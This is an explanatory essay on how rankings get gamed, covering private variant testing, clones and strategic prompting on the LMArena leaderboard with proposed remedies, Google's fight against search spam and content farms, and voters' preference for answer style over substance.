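Every arena score is partly luck, so a developer can gain points by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the highest score. If it tests ten equally good versions for 1,000 battles each, each score has a standard error of about 11 points, and the highest will exceed the versions' true quality by about 17 points on average. With 27 versions, the excess is about 22 points.

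In March 2024, LMSYS (2024) described its procedure for testing unreleased models under code names. The operator collected votes until the score was stable or the developer withdrew the model. It then shared the result privately with the developer and removed the model from the arena. The developer did not have to release the model afterwards.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how developers used these private variants. They collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and traced the unnamed models to their developers. Meta had tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had tested ten. Meta's total was 43 including the leaderboard for models that interpret images. The researchers found no private variants from academic laboratories.

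Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer that competes with these companies on Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared in fewer battles than rival models.

Singh and colleagues also suspected that developers had been testing several versions at once for some time. An experimental version of Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model overtook it on 20 November, and another version of Gemini regained the lead the next day. The researchers thought Google was unlikely to have led twice within a week without parallel testing. This is weak evidence, because Google could also have finished two versions close together.

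To estimate the benefit, the researchers simulated a developer that tests many variants and keeps the best. If S1 to SN are the measured scores of N variants that are equally good on average, then:

E[max(S1, …, SN)] > E[S1]

Here E means the average over many repetitions. The inequality holds whenever there are at least two variants and their scores vary, but it doesn't show how large the gain is. The paper gives conflicting figures for the gain, about 100 points from 10 variants in its summary of findings and about 50 points from 20 in a revised passage. The simulation also showed that a weaker family of models could outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer tested several variants.

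The researchers then ran two tests on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model that can interpret images. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that Cohere had considered about equally good. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

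### Arena's reply

LMArena rejected the 100-point figure. It said the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve centred on 1,200 and reported the highest. A wider curve produces a higher top score, and the researchers had chosen the width arbitrarily instead of estimating it from Arena's votes.

LMArena ran its own simulation with identical models, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, explains that the gain grows slowly with the number of variants and shrinks as votes accumulate. When errors follow a bell curve, the gain is roughly proportional to √(log M / n), where M is the number of variants and n is the number of votes for each. Going from 10 variants to 50 raises the gain by a little under half, while quadrupling the votes halves it. LMArena argued that the gain eventually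 disappears because Arena keeps collecting votes after a model's release.

The note also distinguishes a variant that scores well by luck from one that is better. Developers often produce several versions that differ in quality, and LMArena considers helping them find the best one part of a benchmark's job.

LMArena saw the 17-point gap between the two identical copies as ordinary statistical noise because their margins of error, about 20 points each, overlapped.

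LMArena denied favouring large companies. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as it had capacity for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more models. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. LMArena also objected to the phrase "unstated policy", because it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024.

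### How much did private testing help?

An outside estimate supports LMArena's figure for the gain from luck alone. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, repeatedly resampled 4,676 Arena battles to measure how much scores vary by chance. With a median of 163 votes per model, a developer that picked the best of 27 equally good variants would gain 45 points. At 3,464 votes, the median for a new model on the live leaderboard, the projected gain was 10 points. Adjusted to 50 variants and 3,000 votes, the projection is about 12 points, close to LMArena's 11.

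The larger figures from Singh and colleagues therefore require variants that differ in quality. For a developer to gain 50 points by choosing the best of 20 variants, their measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points. After 3,000 votes, chance alone produces a standard deviation of only about 6 points. Most of the gain would come from choosing a version that voters really prefer. That version may serve users better, or it may just have a more appealing style, as some suspected of the conversational version of Llama 4 that Meta entered.

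However, a gain of 10 points can be worth several places near the top. LMArena's point about overlapping margins of error doesn't address this objection either, because Singh and colleagues had said from the start that the two copies were identical. They argued that a developer could publish the higher score and discard the lower one, and the test showed that chance alone could put four models between the identical copies.

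The advantage also takes time to disappear. LMArena used to list a model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from before its release. Messing estimates that the best of 27 variants would have started with about 13 undeserved points. If Arena keeps the old votes, new votes only dilute the error. An 11-point gain after 3,000 votes falls to about 6.6 points after another 2,000 and to under 3 after another 9,000. By then, the publicity around the model's launch may be over.

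Neither side proved its case on fairness. The rules for testing an unreleased model were public, but LMArena promised to "explicitly state" in future that developers could test several at once, which suggests the rules had been unclear. Singh and colleagues inferred from the absence of academic laboratories that only some developers knew they could do this. But academic laboratories release fewer models, so they may have had less to test. Singh and colleagues still presented private testing and the experiment with identical copies among their main findings at the NeurIPS conference later in 2025.

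Messing's results are more worrying for leaderboards that replace human voters with a single AI judge. Even with 3,464 votes per model, the best of 27 variants would gain 41 points. More votes reduce the luck of which questions come up, but don't remove the judge's quirks or its sensitivity to how its instructions are worded. Averaging three judges and five sets of instructions cut the projected gain to 7 points.

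### The rule on preliminary scores

In its reply, LMArena promised to mark a model's score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had received 2,000 fresh votes.

A broader but vaguer version of the rule has been in force since 18 September 2025. According to the Arena changelog, the label is now "preliminary" and applies to any model tested anonymously before release, even if the developer tested only one. The label stays until the model has "enough fresh votes". Neither the April 2026 policy nor the later version specifies how many votes are enough.

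Arena also added rules for models that it lists shortly before their public release. The developer must confirm in writing that the listed model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the score if the two differ. These rules make it harder for a developer to earn a score with one model and release another.

But the label doesn't show how many variants a developer tested or how the others scored. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every private result permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena has adopted neither proposal. It still shares private results only with the developer and allows several variants, subject to its capacity.

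Arena could remove the luck by calculating a released model's score only from votes cast after its release. It did something similar in July 2026, when it updated several of Claude Fable 5's scores to include only votes from 1 July onwards. Doing this for every model would mean a longer wait for a reliable score.

### Why entering copies can pay

A developer can also gain from luck without private testing by openly entering a model together with a clone, an identical or nearly identical copy. Both appear on the leaderboard, but most readers notice only the highest-ranked one.

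Hays and colleagues call the benefit the "lottery ticket" effect, because each copy gets its own battles and therefore its own chance of a lucky score. Suppose n developers each enter one equally good model. Each has a 1/n chance of coming first. If one of them enters k copies instead, its chance becomes:

k / (k + n − 1)

With ten developers, five copies raise the first developer's chance from 10% to 5/14, or about 36%. Each of the other developers drops from 10% to about 7%, although nobody's model has changed. Ten copies would give the first developer a 53% chance.

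Real models are not equally good, and entering a copy can have side effects. The copy is compared with every other model, which changes all the fitted scores slightly and could hurt the original. Hays and colleagues call this the "new competitor" effect and prove that it becomes small when there are many models and many votes for each pair.

Their main theorem combines the two effects. It assumes a developer wants to come first on one or more leaderboards, such as those for all models, cheap models or models with downloadable weights. Suppose one of its models has a real chance of winning leaderboards that matter to the developer, but there is also a real chance that none of its models will. Then, with enough models and enough votes for each pair, entering one more copy raises the developer's expected benefit. This holds even if every voter is honest and the Bradley-Terry formula describes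 their preferences perfectly.

The theorem requires many votes, but it applies only while the winner remains uncertain. Luck matters less as votes accumulate. If there were enough votes to settle which model was best, a copy would add nothing, and the model would no longer meet the theorem's conditions.

To see how much copies might help in practice, the researchers treated the scores Arena published on 1 January 2026 as the models' true quality. They generated artificial votes, added up to five copies of one model at a time and recorded the highest rank any copy reached. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The largest gains were on the leaderboards for coding, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains were much smaller in the Text Arena, where each pair had more votes.

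The models that gained most had scores close to those of many other models. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing. A model usually in the top three has little room to climb, and models at the bottom tend to be further apart in score.

The simulation gave each copy a full set of new votes. On a real arena, entering more copies doesn't bring in more voters, so every model would get fewer battles and all the scores would become less certain.

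Near-copies also appear on Arena for legitimate reasons. In July 2026, Arena added Claude Opus 5 at two settings, "high" and "max", as separate entries. Users may want to compare the settings, but each one also gets its own chance of a lucky score. Arena removes battles between a model and itself, which can occur when it briefly runs the same model from two sources, but this does not stop a developer from entering a copy under another name.

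### Making developers choose a favourite in advance

Hays and colleagues propose a remedy that works without detecting copies. They call it You-Rank-We-Rank:

1. Each developer ranks its own models from best to worst, without knowing how the votes will turn out.
2. The arena collects votes and calculates Bradley-Terry scores as usual.
3. The arena goes down each developer's list. If a model has scored higher than one that its developer placed above it, the arena lowers its score to match.
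4. The arena ranks all the models by their corrected scores. If two models from the same developer are tied, the one the developer preferred comes first.

Suppose a developer enters two identical copies of a model and lists copy 1 first. The votes happen to give one copy 1,500 points and the other 1,480.

| Scores from the votes | Developer's best score today | Best score under the remedy |
|---|---|---|
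| Copy 1 has 1,500, copy 2 has 1,480 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Copy 1 has 1,480, copy 2 has 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,480 |

The developer currently gets 1,500 either way. Under the remedy, its best score is always copy 1's score, so the second copy no longer helps. Since the copies are identical, the developer cannot know in advance which will score higher by chance.

The researchers proved that entering copies can then bring only a very small benefit when there are many models and votes. In their simulations the average gain was close to zero, though the "new competitor" effect still raised a few models by up to about two places. If developers rank their models correctly, the method also never increases the largest error in the scores. It usually improved the overall ranking even when developers made some mistakes.

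ICML, a machine-learning conference, has tried a related scheme in which authors rank their own papers. But when reviewers' scores contradict an author's order, that scheme in effect averages the conflicting scores, whereas You-Rank-We-Rank uses the lowest.

However, a developer may not want to rank its models honestly. Suppose it has a proprietary model and a slightly weaker one with downloadable weights. Neither can win the main leaderboard, but the weaker one might win the leaderboard for downloadable models. If the developer ranks the proprietary model first, an unlucky score for that model will also lower the other's, so the developer has a reason to put the weaker model first. The arena could prevent this by making the corrections separately on each leaderboard, but two models might then appear in a different order on different leaderboards, which would confuse readers.

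Developers may also be wrong about which of their models is best, and under the basic method even unlimited votes would not correct the mistake. Hays and colleagues suggest following the developer's order only when the margins of error overlap, so that clear evidence from voters takes priority. Private testing could also help developers find out which model voters prefer before they submit their rankings. The arena would need to exclude those votes from the public score, or the old advantage would return.

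A more serious gap remains if developers can add models at any time. A developer could enter one copy, see how it scores, then enter another at the top of its list. The new copy's score would not depend on earlier scores, so the developer could keep entering copies until one scored well by chance. The researchers leave this problem for future work, and under its published policy, Arena does not ask developers to rank their own models.

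### Entering other models to hurt a rival

Fleisig and colleagues studied "strategic nomination", in which someone tries to promote one model by entering copies of a different model that it beats more easily than its rivals do.

If every pair of models has the same number of battles, a Bradley-Terry ranking puts the models in the same order as their average win rates. Suppose model A is trying to overtake model B on a leaderboard that also includes C and D. A does unusually well against C:

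| | A's win rate | B's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Against each other | 45% | 55% |
| Against C | 80% | 70% |
| Against D | 50% | 60% |
| Average | 58% | 62% |
| Average with one extra copy of C | 64% | 64% |
| Average with two extra copies of C | 67% | 65% |

Adding one copy of C ties A with B in the ranking, and adding a second puts A ahead, even though B still beats A more than half the time.

This can happen because models have different strengths and weaknesses. It could not happen if they fitted the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly, since the stronger of two models would then do better against every opponent. Because the advantage comes from real differences between models, it can persist however many votes the arena collects, unlike the advantage from clones.

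Fleisig and colleagues tested the method on their set of about 100,000 Arena votes, adding up to ten copies of whichever model helped the target most. The largest gain was 15 places, from 19th to fourth, and most were between one and seven. Each copy reused the original model's past battles, so any lucky results counted up to eleven times. A real copy would have new battles, so the gains might be smaller.

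Other entries can affect a model's rank even if nobody is cheating. When the researchers removed whole families of models from the data, some of the remaining models shifted by up to four places relative to one another. Removing the same number of battles at random reproduced only part of this movement.

A developer would need Arena's permission to enter the extra models that strategic nomination requires. Arena's April 2026 policy accepted models that were generally available to the public. The later version accepts only "first-party" foundation models, which should make it harder for a developer to enter copies of another developer's model. A developer could still enter several weak models of its own, and Arena would have to decide whether they served any purpose besides improving its rank.

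### Asking questions that suit one model

"Strategic prompting" requires no extra models. If a model is better than its competitors in a particular language or subject, its supporters can ask many questions of that kind and vote honestly. They don't need to know which model wrote which answer.

Fleisig and colleagues found the language in which each model ranked highest and added up to 10,000 copies of past battles in that language. Models gained up to 15 places. Battles in Hungarian lifted Reka Core from 33rd to 18th, and battles in Croatian lifted Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd. Sometimes 500 extra battles were enough to change a model's rank.

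These figures probably overstate what new questions would achieve. The researchers chose the best of about 40 languages for each model and included languages with as few as 20 past battles. A model may have done well in one of them by chance, and copying those battles would repeat the chance result thousands of times. But the method also worked with broad categories such as mathematics and creative tasks, where the largest gain was 14 places. Chance is a less likely explanation there because such categories usually contain many more battles.

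In one extreme case, combining extra models with chosen prompts raised a model by 45 places on a leaderboard of 55. Nine models gained more than ten places.

### Changing how votes count

The researchers knew of no leaderboard with protection against either method. The simplest defence against strategic nomination is to stop developers from entering many similar models at once, which resembles Google's limit on results from the same site. They also tested a change to the calculation itself, called harmonic reweighting. It ranks the models by their head-to-head win rates and gives the wins of a model in place r this weight:

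w = (1 − β) + β/r

The arena chooses β, a number between 0 and 1. When β is 0, all wins count equally, as they do now. When it is 0.75, which the researchers considered the best compromise, a win by the first-placed model has a weight of 1 and a win by the tenth-placed model about 0.33. Battles among weak models then matter less, so adding more weak models has less effect.

Reweighting cut the largest gain from strategic nomination from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. Reweighting therefore limits the largest gains but doesn't prevent small ones, which matter most where scores are close. It also changes the ranking when nobody is cheating, and could make it harder for a low-ranked model to climb because that model's wins count for less.

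The idea comes from elections. Kiribati, a Pacific island country, has used a voting method in which points drop by the same amount with each place on a voter's list, much like the current arena calculation. Nauru uses a harmonic version, in which second place is worth half a point and third place a third of a point. Fleisig and colleagues cite research that found strategic voting and nomination in both countries, though these tactics seemed far less effective in Nauru.

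Reweighting models does not address strategic prompting, so the researchers also suggest grouping prompts by language or subject and giving each group equal weight. That way, 10,000 extra questions in Croatian would not increase Croatian's share of the result. But equal weights would make small groups easier to exploit. If 40 languages each counted for one-fortieth of the score, a language with 50 votes would count as much as English, and a few dozen new votes in it could move a model up the main leaderboard. An arena could reduce this risk by weighting each group by how often people normally ask such questions, and updating the weights slowly enough that a sudden burst of prompts had little effect.

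## What happened when pages were written for the ranking rather than the reader?

Website owners can also raise a page's rank by changing its content. This is harder to police than fake links or clicks, because honest owners also choose their words partly to help people find the page. In *Another step to reward high-quality sites* (2012), Google approved of search engine optimisation that makes a page faster, clearer or easier to find. Content spam is text that scores well on whatever the search engine measures but gives readers little.

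### Keyword stuffing

If a search engine only counts how often the words of a query appear on a page, a page that repeats "cheap flights" 100 times scores 100 times as high as one that uses it once. Site owners therefore packed popular phrases into lists, footers and hidden text.

One remedy was to make repetition less rewarding. In BM25, a formula from the 1990s that researchers still use as a baseline, a word that appears f times on a page of average length adds an amount proportional to:

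f × (k + 1) / (f + k)

With k at a typical value of 1.2, one appearance of a word counts as 1, ten count as 1.96 and 100 count as 2.17. The last 90 appearances add only 0.21, and no amount of repetition can bring the total to 2.2. Google's use of links also made repetition less valuable, and its Penguin algorithm demoted pages for keyword stuffing as well as for manipulated links.

Keyword stuffing later stopped being associated with high rank, at least in searches for product reviews. In *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) found that the highest-ranked pages, on average, repeated the words of their headings least often in the text below, the opposite of what they had expected.

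### Content farms

Content farms published a separate article for each thing people searched for, so they didn't need to repeat a phrase. The best-known was Demand Media, which owned the how-to website eHow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Demand Media posts $6.4-million loss in fourth quarter*, the company's software estimated the advertising revenue an article on particular keywords would earn over several years. More than 7,000 writers then produced 5,000 articles and videos a day, for $10 to $20 each. eHow had several articles on some topics, such as how to spot a fake Rolex.

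This method worked because a site with an article for every phrasing of a question would often have the closest match. It also exploited Google's reliance on links. According to an exhibit published by the U.S. Department of Justice, advertisers built large sites of useless content to attract searchers and show them ads, and Google's engineers had to develop new signals of quality in response.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) describes even cheaper content farms, which paid students 50 cents an article and published thousands of articles on each topic. Kim started Google's page quality team around 2008 to deal with them.

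### How Google built Panda

On 24 February 2011, Google announced the algorithm later known as Panda, after one of its engineers. Google's Amit Singhal and Matt Cutts explained how the company had built it in an interview with Wired that March. Google asked outside raters questions about websites, such as whether they would give the site their credit card details. Engineers then built a program called a classifier to separate the sites that raters trusted from the rest.

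A classifier can use only features that a computer can measure. Suppose raters distrust most sites with very short articles and many advertisements. The classifier learns to give those features weight, and can then predict what raters would think of millions of sites they have never seen. This example is invented because Google kept Panda's real signals secret.

Google's *More guidance on building high-quality sites* (2011) listed 23 questions of the kind its engineers had in mind. They included whether an expert or enthusiast wrote the article, whether the site had overlapping articles on the same topic, and whether readers would expect to see the article in a printed magazine.

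Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) stated that the Panda ranking change noticeably affected 11.8% of queries. Panda applied only to the United States at first. Google checked it against the few dozen sites that people most often blocked with a Chrome browser extension. Panda had not used this data, but it addressed 84% of those sites. This is good evidence that Panda found sites people disliked, but it does not show how many good sites Panda demoted by mistake.

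In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to all searches in English and began to use some of its data on which sites users had blocked. The new signals affected about another 2% of U.S. queries.

Panda could lower the rank of a whole site because of weak pages in one part of it, so Google advised owners to improve, merge or remove those pages. Demoting a site for its pages was less risky than demoting it for its links, because a rival cannot normally publish bad articles on a competitor's site.

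### What happened to Demand Media

eHow initially escaped. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google’s algorithm update?*, cited figures from the ranking tracker Sistrix showing that Panda had hit rival farms such as Mahalo but not eHow. The losses began in the second quarter, according to Demand Media's annual report for 2011, in which the company also disclosed that 54% of eHow's page views came from Google searches.

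The Los Angeles Times reported that eHow's visitors fell from 75.5 million in January 2011 to just under 57 million in July. Demand Media's share price fell from $24.57 in March to $5.62 by October. But the company's revenue from content and media rose 34% that year, so the damage to the business came more slowly than the share price suggested.

Demand Media responded by requiring eHow's writers to have expertise in their subjects. It also removed thousands of redundant articles and halved its spending on cheap how-to pieces. Visitors recovered to 61.3 million by January 2012, but Demand Media reported that its losses of Google traffic in 2013 were larger than any before. The Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* gives figures for U.S. visitors only, which fell from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013.

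### Reviews written for commissions

Many review sites earn money through affiliate marketing, which means they receive a commission when a reader follows their link to a shop and buys something. A reviewer can earn the commission without ever handling the product.

Pages written for the ranking exploit signs of expertise. A real comparative review tends to be long, with a clear structure and phrases such as "we've tested", and it often appears on the site of a well-known publication. Anyone can copy the structure and the phrases with almost no effort. The search consultant Roger Montti explains that Google does not manually check whether the claims on web pages are true, so a false claim to have tested ten vacuum cleaners may go unnoticed.

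From 2021, Google released a series of updates aimed at product reviews, and in its guidelines it asked reviewers for evidence that they had used the product, such as their own photographs. Reviewers can fake or steal photographs too, but that takes more effort than writing a false sentence. In August 2022 Google released the first "helpful content" update, aimed at pages made mainly to attract search traffic.

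### A year of searches for the "best" product

Bevendorff and colleagues tested how well search engines handled these pages. They used 7,392 searches in the form "best" plus a type of product, from "best headphones" to "best anvils", and collected the top 20 results for each from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, which passes on Google's results. They did this once in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, collecting 6.6 million results in total.

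For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that uses BM25 to search a collection of 200 million popular web pages. They also manually classified the sites that appeared most often.

| | Startpage (Google) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% |
| Pages that looked like reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% |
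| Spam sites among the most frequent sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% |

Only 2.35% of pages in the whole collection had affiliate links, but most of the collection was not reviews. ChatNoir is a fairer comparison, although it found fewer of the reviews that the searches were meant to find. Startpage returned 54 pages with affiliate links for every 100 reviews and ChatNoir returned 46, so much of the gap between them may reflect Google's success in finding reviews. Bing returned 71, which is harder to explain that way.

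The highest-ranked pages had the most affiliate links and tended to use simpler, more repetitive language. Reviews with affiliate links also had the least varied vocabulary, measured as the number of different words divided by the total number of words. However, this ratio falls as a text gets longer, and both high-ranked pages and pages with many affiliate links tended to be long, so length could explain part of the result.

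The correlations with rank were almost perfect, some as high as 0.99, but they use the average for each of the 20 positions. Individual pages varied so much that the researchers could not use these features to predict where a particular page would rank.

After Google's updates in August and September 2022, several spam sites disappeared, and the pages with the most affiliate links had noticeably fewer. Affiliate pages slowly recovered between updates. Some spam sites began as apparently genuine review sites, then suddenly switched to publishing masses of product lists copied from Amazon. On Bing, the number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy results fell by almost 70% between February and August 2023, though the researchers could not tell whether Bing had done this deliberately.

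The answer to the question in the paper's title was closer to no than many headlines suggested. Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start, but the pages' vocabulary became less varied on all three engines.

Google told Gizmodo, in *You're Not Imagining It*, that the study covered only product reviews and did not reflect its overall search quality, and that the study had found Google improving and ahead of its competitors. Both points are fair. The researchers chose product reviews because they considered them especially vulnerable, and the study did not measure whether results helped searchers. Google also said that third parties, whom the quoted statement did not name, had found its results for other searches far better than its rivals'.

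A later study, *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025), covered a much wider range of searches. It collected results for more than a million queries while Google completed three broad updates to its ranking and two updates against spam. The updates had no large effect on the average quality of the websites in the results. Searches that attract many spammers, such as those for product reviews, could still have improved without changing the average much.

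### The 2024 policies

In March 2024 Google changed its ranking systems again and announced three new spam policies. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) describes them:

- Scaled content abuse is publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, with little value to readers. An older policy had dealt with automatically generated text, but Google could not always tell whether a person or a program had written a page. Under the new policy, this no longer matters.
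- Expired domain abuse is publishing poor content on a lapsed name to exploit its old reputation, as when a casino site takes over a name that once belonged to a medical site.
- Site reputation abuse is publishing other companies' pages on a trusted site to exploit its rank. A newspaper might rent out a section for coupons, for example. Google gave owners until 5 May 2024 to prepare for this policy, which later became the subject of an EU inquiry.

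All three policies deal with reputation or volume that a page's owner acquired without doing the work it normally requires. They also depend on the owner's purpose, so they have the same difficulty as the definition of an invalid click. Google allows a newspaper to publish coupons if the newspaper is closely involved in choosing them, but outsiders often cannot see how involved it is.

Google expected the ranking changes, together with its earlier work, to reduce low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 40%, according to a statement quoted in Wordtracker's *Google is rolling out the March 2024 core and spam updates*. Google later raised the figure to 45%. Outsiders cannot check either figure because Google did not publish the underlying measurements.

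Some honest sites appear to have suffered. Search Engine Journal quoted a complaint that no legitimate site had recovered in the nine months since an earlier update, and that the March changes had made things worse. Google's representative acknowledged that its systems were imperfect. Such complaints cannot show how many good sites lost rank, because owners of poor sites also tend to consider their work legitimate.

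### Machine-written pages

Language models have made content farming far cheaper. For *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) generated 15 pages for each of 1,172 websites to test a detector of machine-written sites. Their budget was $300, or less than two cents a page. Demand Media had paid its writers at least 500 times as much per article.

Researchers He and Govindan used their detector to find websites whose text came mostly from AI, with little human input. Such sites rose from 2.0% of those they sampled from Common Crawl, a public web archive, in late 2022 to 20.9% between January and July 2026. They also searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions in 2025. Of the sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6% were mostly AI-written. About two-thirds of the searches returned at least one such site in the top 20.

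The detector wrongly flagged only about one in 800 human-written sites in tests, and it often missed text from the newest models, so the true shares are probably higher. The machine-written sites more often sold goods or services than other sites did, made less effort to bring visitors back, and in many cases shared an owner. This fits a business that depends on single visits from search engines, but the detector tested only how a site's text was written, not whether the site was spam.

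Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of pages in Common Crawl contained AI-generated text in August 2026, including pages that people had written and then edited with AI. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

Visokay and colleagues also grouped websites by PageRank. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least connected sites but only 11.6% of pages on the most connected ones. Links therefore still indicate something about how a page was made, but AI text is not necessarily spam, since a small business may use AI to describe its services honestly.

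Google's engineers think that writing pages for the ranking has harmed search. Kim reported in 2025 that people still complained about the quality of pages and that AI was making the problem worse. Google released further spam updates in August and September 2026.

Outsiders may find it harder to measure the effects of these updates. *User First Intelligence* (2026) cites trade press reports that, since September, Google has shown altered results to software it suspects of tracking rankings. One tracking company found altered results on 8% of its pages. Researchers who collect results automatically, as Bevendorff and colleagues did, could now record a page that no searcher would see.

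Some spammers no longer need searchers to visit their pages. *GEOHunter* (2026), a study of a network that publishes content to influence AI answer engines, notes that older search spam had to persuade human readers. An answer engine can repeat a promotional article's claims to someone who never opens the article.

### Did the pressure to rank make any pages better?

Page speed is the clearest case of improvement. In July 2018 Google began using loading speed to rank pages in mobile searches. It later reported that speed measures for the slowest third of traffic had improved by 15–20% that year, after no improvement in 2017, and that people abandoned pages opened from search 20% less often. These are Google's own figures, and faster phones and networks may have contributed. But website owners can hardly make a page seem faster to visitors without actually speeding it up.

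The evidence on writing is more mixed. Demand Media brought in expert writers and removed duplicates from eHow because it had lost rank, and these changes probably made the site more useful. But nobody published a test of whether readers found the new articles better, and the site later lost more traffic. Deleting pages can also be an attempt to rank higher. Gizmodo found that the technology site CNET deleted thousands of articles in 2023 because its staff believed this would improve its performance on Google.

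Expertise is much easier to imitate than speed. Bevendorff and colleagues cite a user study of medical websites in which people saw less expertise in pages more heavily optimised for search. Their own sample included pages with the headings and product lists of a review but no genuine editorial content.

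## Do voters reward style over substance, and does adjusting for style fix it?

A review site can look expert by copying the layout and phrases of a real review, and an AI model can do much the same in an arena. Voters often ask questions they can't answer themselves, so they may judge the two answers partly by length, layout and tone. If they do, a developer can win votes by changing how its model writes without making it more capable.

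### What voters reward besides correctness

Length has the largest measured effect. Scale AI, a company that sells data labelling to AI developers, runs its own voting leaderboard, SEAL Showdown. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally asks them to compare its answer with another model's. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports that answers 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) longer than their competitor won 67% of the time, while answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time.

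These are raw win rates, and a better model may write longer answers because it has more to say. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a much smaller difference in other data, where the chosen answers were on average only about three words longer than the rejected ones. Both results could be right if most pairs of answers are similar in length, because the average difference would then be small even if people strongly prefer the longer answer when the gap is wide.

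Scale AI's users also favoured answers with more formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often answered in plain text, and both ranked low. Users favoured answers that took longer to load, too. Scale AI suspects that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's arena of that name, suggests that quick answers may instead seem more fluent and reliable.

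Voters also seem to prefer warmer answers. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) used an AI model to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time, which LMArena attributes to users who ask a model to "roast" them and want it to comply.

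But tone can correlate with quality. LMArena's example of a negative answer responds to a riddle about how many sisters Sally has, given that she has three brothers, each of whom has two sisters. The answer first lectures the user about unnecessary wording, then says she has seven, when she has one. A voter who rejected it might have disliked the tone or noticed the mistake.

Experiments can separate style from substance by changing one feature of an answer at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) did this with length, structure, jargon, vagueness and flattery, partly using 100 questions from Chatbot Arena. It compared people's choices with those of reward models, which are programs that developers train to predict what people will prefer. The reward models came closest to human preferences on structure, with a gap of about 15%. They also favoured agreeable answers about as much as people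 did, but they favoured jargon and vague statements considerably more. Padding an answer with technical language may therefore help it more with an automated judge than with a voter.

There is less evidence that voters reward confidence. *compar:IA* suggests that voters may favour confident answers even when the information is no better, but it presents this as a likely bias rather than a measured one. It also cites research on "prefix bias", in which the opening of an answer disproportionately influences the reader's choice.

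### How carefully do people vote?

*Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper by Arena's founders, compared the site's voters with experts on battles between GPT-4 Turbo and two weaker models. The experts were asked to check the answers with a search engine before choosing. Ordinary voters agreed with an expert 72–83% of the time, not much less often than two experts agreed with each other (79–90%).

However, one of the weaker models was Llama 2 13B, which was so far behind GPT-4 Turbo that the better answer was often obvious. The test provides little evidence about battles between closely ranked models near the top of today's leaderboard, where both answers may look excellent and only a careful reader would notice an error in one.

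An older experiment is more concerning. In *Style Over Substance*, first posted in 2023, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and AI models to compare answers with deliberate flaws. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Wu and Aji then asked for separate judgments of accuracy and other qualities. This improved the AI models' evaluations, especially on accuracy, but made no significant difference to the crowd workers'.

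Surge AI, a harsh critic of Arena's voters, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The company sells expert labelling, so it profits if developers lose faith in unpaid voters. In one case, the winning answer stated that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though their areas are about 64 and 117 square inches.

That voter clearly made a mistake, but the 52% is hard to interpret. If every vote was a choice between two answers, random votes would have produced a disagreement rate of 50%, so Surge AI's result implies that the votes were no better than chance. Random votes could not produce the large gaps between strong and weak models on the leaderboard. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, which tracks Arena's scores, lists models from 953 points to 1,528, which implies that the best would beat the worst about 96% of the time. The meaning of the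 52% also depends on how Surge AI chose the votes and treated ties, and on how often its own reviewers would disagree with one another.

Careless voting harms a ranking less if the mistakes are random. Suppose careful voters prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, which gives A a lead of 70 points. If 30% of voters click at random instead, A's win rate falls to 57% and its lead to 49 points, but A still ranks higher. If those 30% instead always choose the longer answer, and B's answers are always longer, A wins only 42% of the time and B leads by 56 points. Collecting more votes reduces the effect of random clicks, but not of a preference that many voters share.

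Verifying voters' identities may not remove their preference for style. Scale AI verifies its users and limits each to one account, and 89% of them have a college degree, yet they still favoured long, well-formatted answers. Most of their prompts were everyday questions and conversation, though, so few users were judging answers in their own field.

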